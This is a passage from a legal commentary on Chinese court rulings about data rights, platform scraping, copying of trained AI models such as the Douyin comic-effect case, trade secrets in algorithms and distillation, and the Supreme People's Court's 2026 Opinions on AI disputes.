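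Beijing's rules describe the certificate as proof that the registrant lawfully holds the data and may exercise rights in it. The judges deliberately gave it less weight. According to the Beijing collection, they wanted registration to be useful in court while letting the other side disprove it, and they did not want an administrative record to have too much force before the legislature had settled property rights in data. The commentary suggests that certificates might eventually support a stronger presumption, as land registration does.

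The speakers were not parties to the case, and the certificate should not prevent them from bringing their own claims. The judges accepted the collection as lawful partly because Datatang said it had removed identifying details, so that nobody could identify the speakers from the dataset alone. That is hard to reconcile with Yin's case, where the Beijing Internet Court held that people can recognise a speaker by voice. Most of Datatang's speakers are presumably unknown to the public, but a friend or colleague might still recognise them.

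Certificates have helped other claimants too. Huang and colleagues describe a case about business analytics from Alibaba's Business Advisor platform, apparently the 30-million-yuan Jiangsu case in the SPC's work report. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court treated the claimants' certificate as important evidence that they held the data lawfully. The award was almost 300 times Datatang's, but the certificate does not explain the difference, since the court also found a breach of trade secret law and punished deliberate and serious misconduct.

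On 2 September 2026, the video platform Bilibili received a Shanghai certificate for voice data from Luo Tianyi, a virtual singer whose songs are made with speech synthesis. Xinhua reported that, under existing case law, such a certificate can serve as preliminary evidence that a company has property interests in the data and collected it lawfully, which makes it cheaper for companies to enforce their rights.

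### Protection without an owner

The appeal court protected Datatang's investment without saying that Datatang owned the recordings. This is now the usual approach in Beijing, where the Intellectual Property Court says 95% of its data cases in recent years have involved unfair competition.

Critics can cite the case as evidence that the approach is unpredictable, because two courts found different wrongs on the same facts. Someone advising Yinmu beforehand would have had to guess whether the judges would care more that the recordings were public or that the licence banned commercial use. Zhang Chi and colleagues, in their 2026 report on AI and data, say the case exposed the lack of a clear rule on who has rights in unoriginal data. They also argue that without uniform standards, companies cannot be confident that the law will protect their spending on data.

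The problem predates this dispute. Wang and Lin (2024) trace it to the specific provisions on internet competition that the legislature had added to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The categories in those provisions were flawed, so courts kept resorting to catch-all wording.

The law's 2025 ban on taking or using data by improper means would probably not have made the result much easier to predict. Yinmu did not need to commit fraud or get around technical protections, because Datatang had put the recordings online. A similar case would still depend on the general clause unless judges count breaking a licence as another improper means.

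Unfair competition law also protects a dataset only against businesses. Feng, Deng and Xue (2026) explain in *Interpretation of the "Data Clause" of the Anti-Unfair Competition Act* that the new data provision likewise applies to "operators". If a student reposted the 200 hours of speech on a personal page, Datatang would struggle to bring the same claim, even though the copies could spread just as far. If Datatang owned the dataset as property, it could sue the student as well as the competitor. Huang and colleagues accept that unfair competition law is useful at an early stage because it does not require a new property right, but warn that it may be insufficient as data deals become more frequent and complex.

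The best argument for the courts' approach is that other people can still use the data. Another company may record its own 1,505 hours of Mandarin, even if the result closely resembles Datatang's. A researcher may train a model on the published 200 hours within the terms of the licence. Judges also don't have to divide ownership among the speakers, the company that recorded them and anyone who checked the transcripts. The law professor Meng Yanbei says the 2025 provision similarly helps to avoid unresolved disputes over ownership, according to MLex's *New data clause in China's unfair competition law hailed as 'key breakthrough'* (2025).

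The appeal court's correction on secrecy strengthens this argument. Lü Bingbin (2024), of Fudan University, argues in *数据知识产权登记* that protecting data as trade secrets obstructs access and circulation, so the law should not give companies more reason to choose secrecy. If only secret data had protection, Datatang would have had good reason not to release any of its recordings. Under the appeal ruling, a company can share part of a dataset on stated conditions and still act against a competitor that breaks them.

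However, one sentence in the appeal court's summary goes too far. It forbids anyone to distribute a dataset publicly without the holder's consent if the holder collected it lawfully and on a substantial scale. It does not mention competition, dishonesty or harm. Read literally, it would give the holder control over distribution much like a copyright owner's, but without copyright's time limit or its exceptions for uses such as research and news reporting. Later courts should read the sentence in light of the facts of the case, where a competitor broke published conditions for its own commercial benefit.

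## Taking data from platforms: the 2025 guiding cases

Unlike Datatang, which made its own recordings, online platforms mostly hold material that other people supplied, such as videos, comments, job histories and prices. A platform that sues a copier must therefore show what claim it has to the data. The SPC addressed that question on 28 August 2025, when it published its 47th group of guiding cases, the first on data. It wanted judges to decide such disputes consistently, according to China Daily's *SPC releases landmark data-related cases to guide adjudication* (2025), and said that courts had concluded twice as many data cases in 2024 as in 2021.

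| Guiding case | Dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 262 | A video app copied another app's short videos, user details and comments | Unfair competition |
| 263 | A platform let users bring in their own data from another platform | Lawful |
| 264 | A data company turned a steelmaker's published prices into a data product | Lawful |
| 265 | A learning app made users fill in a personal profile before they could use it | Infringement of personal information rights |
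| 266 | A "pay after use" service collected information about users' creditworthiness | Lawful |
| 267 | Someone ordered to hand over an online account gave up only the password | Insufficient, because the identity details had to change too |

The first three guiding cases are disputes between businesses over the use of data, and the defendant won two of them. This selection is more permissive than earlier case law would suggest. Wei Yuanshan (2023), in *我国反不正当竞争法商业数据专条的制度构建*, found 32 disputes over business data, and the court accepted the scraping as proper in only four. Claimants tend to sue when they expect to win, so the figure doesn't measure how much scraping is lawful. But a lawyer who knew only those rulings could easily have concluded that anyone who copies from a platform will lose.

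### The copied videos

In Guiding Case 262, the defendant's app carried 50,392 short videos that matched videos on the claimant's app. A match alone proves little, because people often post the same clip in several places, but these files still contained the claimant's own code, Feng and colleagues report. The defendant's app also had 127 comments identical to the claimant's, down to the order and punctuation, and 15,924 of the 19,079 sets of user details that came with the videos were the same on both apps.

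The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing found that the claimant had a business interest worth protecting in the collection of videos as a whole, even though it had not made them. The court reached this conclusion because users had agreed to let the claimant collect and use their material, and the claimant had spent heavily on storing, processing and displaying it.

The Han Kun lawyers note that the defendant had permission from neither the users nor the claimant. The defendant offered the public the same videos and comments, so viewers had less reason to open the original app. The courts held that this was unfair competition under the general clause because it substantially replaced the claimant's service and disrupted competition.

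The ruling is useful because it lets a platform sue when its users probably wouldn't. Someone whose holiday clip appears on another app is unlikely to sue, and one who did could stop the copying of only a few videos.

### Two uses that the courts allowed

The defendant in Guiding Case 263 also moved data from another platform without that platform's consent. It offered "account linking", which let users authorise it to fetch their data from accounts elsewhere. The court accepted that the other platform had a protectable interest in its data, but held that the platform could not stop users from reasonably processing or transferring their own data. Chang Tsi & Partners' *A New Breakthrough* (2025) notes that the data went only to the user's own account and did not enter the defendant's public data resources.

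CMS lists three conditions for such a service. Users must authorise it explicitly, the processing must stay within what they would reasonably expect, and the service must not disrupt competition.

Account linking could hurt a platform's business more in the long run than copied videos, because people who can take their history with them can leave more easily. The court evidently did not count that as harm, and it was right, because losing users to a service they prefer is ordinary competition. The video app, by contrast, had taken other people's material without being asked and shown it to everyone.

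Guiding Case 264 concerned facts that a company had published itself. *明晰数字权益边界 保障创新发展活力* (Zhang, Jiang and Guo, 2026) describes what is evidently the same case, which the Shanghai High People's Court republished as a typical case in July 2026. A steelmaker regularly posted its factory prices in a customer WeChat group that anyone could join. The defendant collected these prices and steel traders' prices from WeChat groups, phone calls and contracts. It ran them through its own algorithm and published the results as data products, including one that carried the steelmaker's name.

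The steelmaker thought this product was inaccurate and asked the defendant to withdraw it. When the defendant refused, the steelmaker sued, claiming that its prices were confidential and that the defendant had infringed its data rights. Two Shanghai courts dismissed the claim. They found that the prices were public, that the defendant had collected them properly, and that its use of them did not affect the steelmaker's core interests. The steelmaker had no valid evidence that the product was inaccurate.

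The judges borrowed the language of data property rights from government policy. They said the steelmaker had a right to hold the data, the defendant had exercised a right to process and use it, and both could exercise their rights at once. Data is "non-rivalrous" (one person's use leaves as much for everyone else), and the judges thought an absolute right to exclude others would create isolated "data islands". *案例分析视角下的主体数据权益限定* (Guo Yanfang, 2026) reads the case as a signal that the courts will put the policy into effect. But the steelmaker's right gave it no power over someone who had obtained the prices lawfully, so the steelmaker would have been no worse off without the right.

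The courts' reliance on consent is less convincing. They noted that the steelmaker had not objected to the collection when it made and performed its contract with the defendant, so the defendant could assume that it agreed. But the steelmaker objected later, and during the lawsuit it told some of its agents not to give the defendant its prices. If consent mattered, the courts should have explained why withdrawing it made no difference. The rest of their reasoning fits better with the view that consent was irrelevant because the prices were public. Under that view, the only practical remedy for a company in the steelmaker's position is to stop posting prices where anyone can read them.

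### Did the claimant hold the data lawfully?

According to Feng and colleagues, courts in these disputes usually examine the claimant's interest first, then the defendant's conduct, then the harm, and finally weigh everyone's interests together.

To have an interest in data, the claimant must actually control it and have a lawful source for it, such as a statute, an agreement with users or its own collection from public channels. The claimant must also have invested in the data and gain some commercial advantage from it, as Datatang did.

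Possessing data is therefore not enough to win an unfair competition claim. A games company lost such a claim in the Guangzhou Internet Court against a cloud gaming service, which let people play the company's game without downloading it and collected players' account and game data with their consent. The court treated this as raw data that the players had mainly created. The defendant had not broken any protection measures or prevented the games company from collecting the same data, so its collection was not unfair competition.

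The SPC has endorsed a similar limit. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases 2025 Annual Report on Legal Application Issues* translates its summary of a Shanghai ruling on aggregated payment, a service that lets shops accept several payment apps through one system. According to the summary, when several parties have a stake in data, courts should divide the rights mainly by how much each contributed. Handling the data does not give an operator a protectable interest if it cannot show that it improved the data or added value.

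The same SPC report includes a ruling in favour of an online encyclopedia. The platform had processed a large amount of user data into a dataset suitable for commercial use, so it could stop competitors from taking the data unlawfully. A Shenzhen court went further, holding that a platform for simulated share trading was entitled to analytical data that could not be traced to individual users. The defendant had scraped the platform's automated trading data to offer its own members a "clone" service that placed real orders, and had to pay 19.5 million yuan, according to the Han Kun lawyers.

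The principle is reasonable, but the "investment" requirement can be easy for a large company to meet. Every big platform spends money on storage and servers, and the Haidian court counted storage and transmission in the video case. If those costs were always enough, there would be little difference between raw data and a protected collection. The payment ruling is a useful check because the court considered what the operator had added to the data.

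### How did the defendant get it?

Disguising a scraping program usually counts against a defendant, even if some of the data is public. The company behind a service called iDataAPI made its program look like many real users of the social media platform Weibo. This gave it access to a special data interface. It sold the data it collected, including background data that did not appear on Weibo's pages.

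The company's website advertised its price per 100 requests and a total of more than 2.1 billion requests by 29 May 2019. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court used these figures to estimate the company's gains at more than 20 million yuan and awarded the full 20 million that the platform had claimed. The company disputed this but never produced its accounts, so the Guangdong High People's Court upheld the award.

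In another case, the defendant said it had crawled only public pages. The claimant's servers had no normal record of such visits, so the Haidian court inferred that the defendant had posed as users or sent simulated requests directly to them. Companies that crawl openly should keep their own records, since a court may otherwise have only the claimant's logs.

The SPC's typical intellectual property cases of 2025 include a more complicated example. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Typical Intellectual Property Cases of People's Courts* translates the court's account. The defendants used price-comparison plugins, among other means, to obtain shoppers' cookies, small files that a website uses to recognise a visitor. They used the cookies to get past an e-commerce platform's defences and collect product data on a massive scale, and sold services such as price monitoring and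 market analysis.

The Ningbo Intermediate People's Court distinguished three kinds of data. For public data, it said, judges should separate fair use from improper collection. For data that a platform discloses conditionally, they should look at what the platform authorised and how the defendant used the data. Non-public data should receive stronger protection. The defendants had gone beyond normal access, interfered with the platform's security and infringed some shoppers' privacy. The platform's operators received 5 million yuan of the 20 million they had asked for.

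### Does the new product replace the old one?

The Han Kun lawyers call substantial replacement the key question in scraping cases. It explains the video case well, since the defendant offered the same videos to the same kind of viewer. It also explains why the steelmaker lost, since buyers who need steel cannot use a price index instead.

Liu Jianchen (2025), in *反不正当竞争法一般条款的保护限度*, argues that courts protect too much under the general clause and would make replacement a strict requirement. A competitor would act unfairly only if it substantially replaced a company in its main market, whose income gives the company enough reason to keep investing. The competitor could freely use data in a side market or an independent by-product of the main business. The steelmaker's prices are almost exactly such a by-product.

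Under this test, the Ningbo case would have been much harder for the claimants to win. People do not shop on a price-monitoring service, so the platform's operators would have had to show that selling market data was part of their main business. The Ningbo court relied instead on the intrusive way the data was collected and on harm to shoppers and the market.

The main advantage of Liu's approach is that it would leave more room for new products. It would be difficult to apply to a platform that earns money from advertising, memberships and data services. Liu suggests starting with ordinary judgment, then checking income or investment, and then using a hypothetical test, but each step gives the parties something else to argue about. The approach also deals poorly with a scraper that does not compete for customers but overloads the servers or steals users' credentials. Courts need to be able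 to stop that conduct regardless of what the scraper sells.

Whether a model replaces the platform it was trained on will matter a great deal to AI developers. The Han Kun lawyers say the courts will find unfair competition if a developer scrapes a platform without permission and its model then performs similar functions and draws users away. A chatbot that recommends restaurants could draw users away from a review site without displaying any of its reviews. A translation model trained on the same reviews probably would not. A developer scraping data for a general model may not know yet whether the model will replace the platform.

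### What do users and the public gain or lose?

Finally, judges consider other people's interests, which can help either side. In the video case, the defendant had used people's names and pictures without asking, which counted against it. In the steel case, the public interest in circulating data helped the defendant. According to Chang Tsi & Partners, the court's view is that data should generally flow freely unless it is a state secret, a trade secret or personal information.

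The Ningbo court found that the defendants' products harmed the public by containing inaccurate data and by helping some business customers exert unreasonable control over prices. Inaccurate data is a weak reason to protect a platform from competition, because customers can stop paying for bad data. Control over prices is a real concern if, for example, a manufacturer uses price monitoring to pressure retailers that offer discounts. The court's summary does not mention any benefit from price comparison, although shoppers had presumably installed the plugins to find lower prices.

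The guiding cases on personal information limit what a platform can lawfully collect. In January 2021, the operator of two English-learning apps used phone numbers it had obtained from a man named Luo at an offline event to open accounts for him. When he logged in to see what they were, he had to give his occupation, education and level of English, with no option to skip the questions. He sued for deletion of his information, an apology and 2,900 yuan, according to *Top court emphasizes need to protect personal information* (Cao, 2025).

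The operator said it needed the profile for automated decisions about what to show Luo. Companies may process personal information without consent if this is necessary for a contract with the person. The Beijing Internet Court held that information is necessary only if the basic service, or an extra one that the user has chosen, could not work without it. It consulted regulators' list of the information necessary for common types of app, which includes only a phone number for learning apps. Luo's agreement was also not voluntary, since he had to answer or give up using the app. The court ruled in his favour in August 2022, and the SPC made the ruling Guiding Case 265.

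Feng and colleagues use Luo's case to explain what counts as a lawful source of data. If they are right, a platform that forced its users to provide profile information could have trouble suing a competitor that copied it. This would give platforms a commercial reason to respect privacy, but it could also leave users worse off, because a second company would have their information and the first could not stop it. A court could avoid that result by letting users or regulators act against both companies.

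Guiding Case 266 applied the same test of necessity and reached the opposite result. Huang sued a company that let customers use a service first and pay later. The company needed to know something about a customer's creditworthiness to decide whether to extend credit, so that information was necessary for the contract. The court also considered that the company had collected as little information as it could and had told customers clearly what it was doing.

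In Guiding Case 267, a court had ordered a person named You to hand over an online account to a media company. This person supplied the password, but the account was still tied to their verified identity and phone number. The court held that the company did not fully control the account until those details changed. If the person refuses to cooperate, the court may order the platform to help. A platform therefore cannot treat an account as permanently linked to its first registered user once a court has decided that someone else is entitled to it.

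### The data clause

In Guiding Case 262, the courts could apply only the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Wei Yuanshan had complained that relying on this clause also made it hard for regulators to step in. The revised law, in force since 15 October 2025, includes a specific rule on taking data (Article 13, paragraph 3).

A claimant must prove four things under this data clause. It must have held the data lawfully. The defendant, also a business operator, must have obtained or used the data by fraud, by coercion, by evading or breaking "technical management measures", or by other improper means. The conduct must have harmed the claimant's lawful interests, and it must have disrupted competition in the market. If the court cannot determine the claimant's losses or the defendant's gains, it may award up to 5 million yuan.

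Under the general clause, a judge could start from the lack of permission and ask whether the defendant had behaved ethically. The main change is that a platform in the position of the claimant in the video case would now also have to show that the defendant had obtained or used the videos by improper means.

How much this changes depends on what counts as a technical management measure. Many websites publish a robots file, a short text that lists the pages automated programs should avoid but does not block access to them. The legal scholar Kong Xiangjun, whom Feng and colleagues cite, argues that such a notice is enough, because the measure only has to declare that the holder objects. Feng and colleagues warn that if courts treat every breach of a platform's restrictions as unlawful without assessing the damage, platforms will be able to decide alone who may use data.

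The clause has no exceptions, but Kong would deal with this problem when judging harm, excusing a defendant that took too little data to do substantial damage, did not conflict with the holder's normal business, or otherwise acted in good faith. This is workable, though it removes much of the certainty the clause was supposed to bring. If a line in a text file is enough to make collection improper, a search engine, a researcher's start-up and a pirate site may all have used improper means, and each would have to wait for a judge to assess the harm. A stricter reading, requiring the defendant to have got past a real barrier such as a login, would let businesses judge their legal position in advance.

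The Beijing Internet Court did not have to choose in its first ruling under the clause, announced in June 2026. Wang had used several phone numbers to open accounts on a professional networking platform and had paid for business memberships. Wang then wrote a crawler that got around the login checks and access limits, used it to copy members' names, jobs and education to another website, and sold passwords to that site. According to Sun Mantao (2026), in *王某使用多个账号爬取平台用户数据*, Wang argued that the site sold access for only 1 to 15 days, offered only profile searches, and served people with brief, simple needs whom the platform did not cater for.

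The court rejected this and held that Wang had taken users and market share from the platform and substantially replaced its main business. It ordered Wang to pay 200,000 yuan plus more than 30,000 yuan in costs, and nobody appealed. Short-term access could well have attracted people who would otherwise have bought a membership, though some of Wang's customers would probably never have paid the platform's price.

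The clause does not mention investment or replacement, but the court relied on both. It defined lawfully held data as a collection the platform had built through substantial investment and that gave it a commercial advantage, much as the courts had in the video case. The guiding cases, including the two that the defendants won, therefore remain useful under the new law. Zhang Qian, a judge of the court, told Beijing Daily (2026) that the clause was meant to mark the limits of obtaining and using data.

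Those limits are still unclear for someone who did not do the scraping. An AI developer might buy a dataset from a broker that had broken into a platform to get it. The clause forbids "using" data by improper means, but the developer has paid for the data and may not know where it came from. Wei had proposed that the law expressly cover later use and disclosure, as well as people who help others obtain data improperly. If the developer knew about the break-in, a court could hold it liable by treating the purchase as another improper means. That would be harder to justify if the developer had asked reasonable questions and received false answers.

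Judges can also still apply the general clause. In one of nine typical cases that the Supreme People's Court published on 9 September 2026, a court had applied it to a software company that used AI to mass-produce fake reviews of another company's product and attract customers to its own. The SPC again urged caution, reserving the clause for new conduct that is seriously harmful and clearly blameworthy. Copying public data without bypassing any barrier will often not meet that standard, unless the copier also breaks a published condition, as Yinmu did with Datatang's recordings.

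## Copying a trained AI model: the Douyin case

A company can copy a rival's trained AI model as well as its data. The model is a computer file, so anyone who obtains it can use it without collecting data or paying for training. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled on such copying in a suit brought by Douyin, the company behind TikTok's Chinese counterpart. The dispute concerned a video effect that turns faces into comic drawings. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) calls the decision the first Chinese ruling to treat a model's structure and parameters as an interest that the Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects. The SPC made the ruling a typical case that September.

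### How Douyin made the model

*人工智能3.0*, a collection of essays on AI from the law firm Zhong Lun, explains structure and parameters with the equation y = ax + b. The structure is the form of the equation, which multiplies the input by one number and adds another. The parameters are those two numbers, a and b. A programmer writes them into ordinary software, but in machine learning the developer supplies examples and the computer looks for numbers that fit. If an input of 1 should give 5 and an input of 2 should give 7, then a must be 2 and b must be 3.

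An image model has a far more complicated structure and many more parameters. Douyin's was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of numbers across a picture to pick out and change its features. Developers choose the size of the grids and how far each one moves at each step, and training sets the numbers inside them.

Douyin's staff first chose a style for the drawings, which had to be attractive and still look like their subjects. Artists then drew comic versions of more than 50,000 publicly available photographs of real people. Even at ten minutes each, that would take over 8,000 hours.

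The developers based the model on CycleGAN, a published design for turning one kind of picture into another. They trained it on pairs of photographs and drawings, and kept adjusting the structure, the parameters and the pairs. When the model kept making a mistake, artists corrected the drawing by hand and the developers retrained the model. Douyin added the finished effect to its app on 15 June 2020.

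### The evidence of copying

Fifty days later, a company called Yiruike launched a "girl comic" effect in its camera app, B612. Douyin sued in the Chaoyang District People's Court in Beijing and asked for more than 5 million yuan. Yiruike replied that an outside developer had built its effect independently.

Yiruike could have obtained the model from Douyin's app, which put a copy on every user's phone. According to expert evidence, a technician could extract and decrypt that copy. When the two effects processed the same photographs, the results matched in overall style, facial details and flaws. Comic effects from other companies produced clearly different pictures. The shared flaws are the strongest evidence of copying, because two teams trying to draw attractive faces may draw similar eyes but are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

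The experts also compared the models themselves. The Beijing collection lists their structure, convolutional layer data, resolution and activation functions (formulas that determine how strongly each unit passes on a signal) as highly similar. Even if both developers had started from CycleGAN, that would not explain the similarity, because the experts found that Douyin had designed its model specially for one Japanese comic style and that it differed clearly from other models of the same family. The few differences between Douyin's model and Yiruike's had little effect on the pictures.

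The court then told Yiruike to prove that it had developed its model independently. Yiruike never produced adequate records of how the model was designed, trained or tuned, so the judges found it highly probable that the company had used Douyin's. Shifting the burden was reasonable because Douyin had already shown that Yiruike had the opportunity to copy its model and that the two models closely matched, and only Yiruike or its contractor could have had the records.

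The comparison has a weakness, though. Liao Huijiao of Tongji University notes in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数* (2026) that the "parameters" the court listed included the size of the grids and the distance they move. Developers choose these settings before training; the model does not learn them. Two developers can choose the same settings, but separate training runs almost never produce the same learned numbers, because training normally starts from random values. Matching settings are therefore weaker evidence of copying than matching learned numbers, which would have been close to conclusive, and the court needed the shared flaws and Yiruike's missing records to support them.

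### Why the court protected the model

The Chaoyang court found unfair competition under the general clause. It awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, less than a third of what the company had sought, and dismissed Douyin's other claims. Yiruike appealed and lost.

The appeal court held that Douyin had a competitive interest in the model because it had invested heavily in it and had gained users and income from it. Yiruike had saved the cost of the drawings and the training by using the model directly. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* translates the SPC's summary, which adds that the two companies were soon competing for the same users with effects that could largely replace each other. The judges also thought that if companies could take models freely, fewer would pay to develop them.

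The court still had to explain why Yiruike's conduct was dishonest. It said that AI companies recognise a rule against directly using, without permission, a structure and parameters that someone else has improved through training. Liao objects that the judges did not show why such use breaks business ethics, and that they inferred Yiruike's wrongdoing too quickly from Douyin's advantage. The criticism is fair, since the court could have cited industry codes or common licence terms, as the Datatang court cited a published licence. But it is hard to imagine an AI company that would accept a rival extracting and selling its model.

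Yiruike had two other defences. It said that Douyin's model came from open-source software, but the trial court found no evidence of a licence that would have required Douyin to share its improvements. It also said that Douyin had obtained the training photographs unlawfully. The trial court thought this irrelevant, and the appeal court said Yiruike had not proved that the photographs were directly connected with the choice and use of the model's structure and parameters.

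The appeal court's answer is unconvincing, because the parameters came from training on those photographs and the artists' drawings of them. The same judges relied on that training when describing Douyin's investment. A better answer is that anyone whose rights Douyin had infringed could sue it, but that this would not entitle Yiruike to the model. Zhong Lun compares the position to an unauthorised adaptation of a novel, which the law protects from copying by others even though the adapter has infringed the novelist's rights. It suggests that a court might still recognise the interest of a developer with tainted data, but refuse it damages or an order to stop the copying.

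That would be more lenient than the platform cases, where claimants first had to show a lawful source for their data. Courts will need to decide whether a company can avoid that requirement by using the data to train a model.

### Copyright, patents and secrecy

Douyin had also claimed copyright in the comic pictures that the effect produced. The trial court looked for an act of creation at each stage and rejected the claim. It classed the artists' drawings as data collection and the training as making a tool. When a user applied the effect, the face largely determined the picture, which left no room for personal expression. This is consistent with *Li v. Liu*, where the court also treated the model's designers as toolmakers, although Li had made choices that Douyin's users could not.

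Douyin claimed copyright only in the pictures, and neither side raised copyright on appeal, so no court decided whether a model can be a work under copyright law. The headline of China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, that copyright law cannot protect AI models, therefore goes too far. Each of the artists' drawings may well have been such a work, but Douyin accused Yiruike of copying the model, not the drawings.

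Zhong Lun suggests that copyright might protect the code that defines a model's structure, as it protects other software, but a rival could often avoid infringement by writing new code for the same structure. The argument is even weaker for parameters, because nobody writes them. Liao compares the developer's choices to throwing a red crayon into a machine in the hope of getting an apple, because they set the direction but do not determine the numbers that come out.

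A patent can protect a technical method, such as a new way of training a model, if the inventor publishes it. A model's learned numbers are not a method, and a patent listing them would protect little more than that exact set, so a rival could avoid it by altering them slightly. Douyin might also have struggled to patent its adaptation of CycleGAN. Draft examination guidelines of April 2025 treat merely applying a known algorithm to counting ships as lacking an inventive step. They would allow a patent for a network that grades scrap steel, because the steel's irregular shapes required real changes to the model and its training. Douyin would have had to show that comic faces also required such changes.

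Zhong Lun thinks Douyin was prudent not to rely on trade secret law, even though companies usually keep their models' parameters confidential. Douyin had put its model on users' phones, and the law allows reverse engineering, which means taking apart a product obtained through open channels to learn its technology. Douyin had no evidence that an employee had leaked the model or that Yiruike had broken into its systems. Most likely, someone had extracted the model from the app, and Yiruike could have defended that as reverse engineering.

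This creates the most serious problem with the ruling. Liao asks why the general clause should forbid extraction if trade secret law permits it. One answer is that the trade secret exception exists so that people can learn how a product works. Someone who studies Douyin's model and builds another adds their own work, but installing the extracted file requires no understanding of the model. The court should have drawn that distinction, because without it developers cannot tell whether they may still lawfully open a rival's app to study its design.

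In its commentary in the Beijing collection, the Beijing High People's Court recognises the danger of protecting too much and warns judges not to treat unfair competition law as a "master key". It says similarities are lawful if they come from public technology or legitimate improvement, or if the products do substantially different things.

The general clause also leaves gaps. It may not cover someone who adapts a comic model's parameters to analyse medical images, since that person does not compete with Douyin. It also does not easily cover an anonymous leaker, such as the person who put Meta's Llama parameters online in 2023, within a week of Meta offering them to approved researchers. Liao proposes a separate right in parameters that would last ten years and allow reverse engineering for research, evaluation and safety assessment. Those exceptions would be valuable, but the ten-year term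 is long for software that may be out of date in two years.

### Secrets built from public parts

In an earlier case, (2021) Yue 03 Min Chu No. 3843, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court did protect an algorithm as a trade secret. Wu Lili and Zheng Tianyu, also of Han Kun, describe it as the first such ruling in China. The claimant ran an app that recommended content to users. The defendant, whose development team shared some members with the claimant's, used a substantially identical recommendation algorithm to raise money and launch a competing app.

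The defendant pointed out that every model in the algorithm was public. The court accepted this, but held that the claimant's choice of models, their order and the weight given to each were secret. The claimant had tested as many as ten thousand algorithms to find a combination whose parts did not interfere with one another.

Douyin's reliance on CycleGAN would therefore not have ruled out a trade secret claim. The obstacle was that Douyin had given every user a copy of its model. A developer can avoid this by running the model on its own servers and sending users only the results, but some effects work better on the phone, where they need no connection and images of the user's face can stay on the device. The Douyin ruling makes it less risky for developers to put their models on users' phones.

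An SPC judgment of 25 December 2025, (2023) Zui Gao Fa Zhi Min Zhong No. 1503, adds a rule about proof. The claimant had developed software that recognises where a fingertip is pointing on a page so that a device can read the text aloud. Its technology chief left to found a new company, and three core developers followed. The new company was supplying similar technology for a learning tablet less than two months after its founding, whereas the claimant had needed 17 months.

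The claimant's secrets were its training code and a database of nearly a million labelled images. It had restricted access to both and made staff sign confidentiality agreements. The defendants said they had built their version from open-source code. The SPC replied that the hard part was combining such code into a first model and then training it on large amounts of data, and that nobody would ordinarily manage this from scratch in two months. Since the defendants had had access to the secrets and their technology was substantially the same, they had to prove a lawful source. They could not, so the SPC overturned the earlier judgment and held all five defendants jointly liable.

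Wu and Zheng conclude that claimants can now rely on how a product performs and how quickly a rival built it, instead of comparing code line by line. That helps when claimants can't get the rival's code, but speed alone is risky evidence. Engineers will solve a problem faster the second time, and the law lets them take their general skill to a new job. The images are a better sign of copying, because a million pictures still have to be labeled however experienced the engineers are. A new company that hires from a competitor should keep records of where its training data came from, starting on the first day.

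### Training on another model's outputs

Yiruike could have imitated the effect without extracting Douyin's model, by putting thousands of selfies through the app, saving the comics and training its own model on the pairs. In this method, which developers call distillation, a new model learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The new model might copy the old one's style and even its flaws, but it would have its own learned parameters.

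Liao cites a commentator who suspects that this is what happened. Distillation would explain the matching pictures but not the matching structures, since a comic drawing does not reveal the design of the network that made it. Yiruike could have copied the structure separately and then trained it on Douyin's outputs. A comparison of the learned numbers could have ruled out this possibility.

The court found that Yiruike had used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model directly, so its ruling does not settle whether distillation, which means training a new model on another model's output, is unfair. Part of the court's reasoning would still apply, because a company that trains on Douyin's comics also avoids paying artists for 50,000 drawings, and the resulting effect could draw away just as many users. If saved investment and lost users are enough to make competition unfair, then distillation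 is unfair too.

The court's ethical rule covers only direct use of a model's structure and parameters. A company that distils a model still has to choose a structure, collect outputs and pay for training. It learns from what the product shows its users, as competitors have long done. Liao would therefore keep distillation outside the proposed right in parameters and judge it separately. Treating every use of outputs as copying would also give developers control over pictures and text that, if anyone owns them, belong to the users who asked for them.

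How the company obtained the outputs may matter more. If it opened thousands of fake accounts or bypassed usage limits, the developer could argue that the company took data by improper means under the 2025 data clause, though the developer would have to show that it lawfully held the outputs. If the developer's terms forbid training competing models, it could sue for breach of contract or, following the Datatang ruling, argue that ignoring published conditions is dishonest. These arguments would be of little help against a company that collected comics that Douyin's users had posted on other sites.

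## The September 2026 Opinions on AI disputes

The rulings on copied pictures, voices, datasets and models came from courts whose judgments do not bind one another. On 7 September 2026 the SPC gave those courts common guidance in its Opinions on trying cases involving AI disputes (Fafa [2026] No. 10), which took effect the same day. Its 24 articles cover general principles (1–2), liability for harm (3–11), intellectual property (12–16), procedure and crime (17–20), and the courts' own working methods (21–24).

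### How the SPC wrote the Opinions

The SPC set up a drafting group in 2025. In *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, Jiang Peishan (2026) reports that the group reviewed the AI questions judges had often asked on the Court Answers Platform, the rulings in the case database, and foreign law. It also consulted local courts, companies, scholars and government departments. The SPC's adjudication committee then examined the draft word by word.

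The committee made the draft tougher in several places. It asked for protection for dead people whose likeness others recreate with AI, and for a firmer statement on crime, which became article 20. It argued that companies should not profit from AI without taking responsibility. Shen Weixing, of Tsinghua University, told the broadcaster CCTV in *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the biggest argument during drafting was over whether rules would hold back technology and industry.

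The SPC issued the Opinions as a judicial policy document instead of a judicial interpretation, which Finder attributes to the slow drafting of interpretations. Time can't be the whole reason, since the SPC spent at least eight months on the Opinions and submitted them to the same committee that approves interpretations. The SPC also expects to revise the Opinions, which probably matters more. The drafters told the committee that AI was at an early stage and that courts had too little experience with it. They gave this as their reason for leaving some questions open, but it is also a reason to avoid a formal rule on the questions they did answer.

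This form makes the influence of the Opinions hard to trace. A court that follows article 7 on false chatbot answers will cite the Civil Code as the basis for its judgment, and readers may not be able to tell whether the Opinions changed the result.

### How judges decide who was at fault

Under article 3, a claimant must prove fault unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumed fault. The Hangzhou Internet Court had already applied that default to Liang's claim over the non-existent campus. The Supreme People's Court's notice adds new factors for judges to weigh. They should consider how the defendant used the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, how serious the risk was and how many people it could affect. For developers and providers, they should also consider what precautions the company took and what was technically possible. For users, they should consider whether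 the person could foresee and control the harm.

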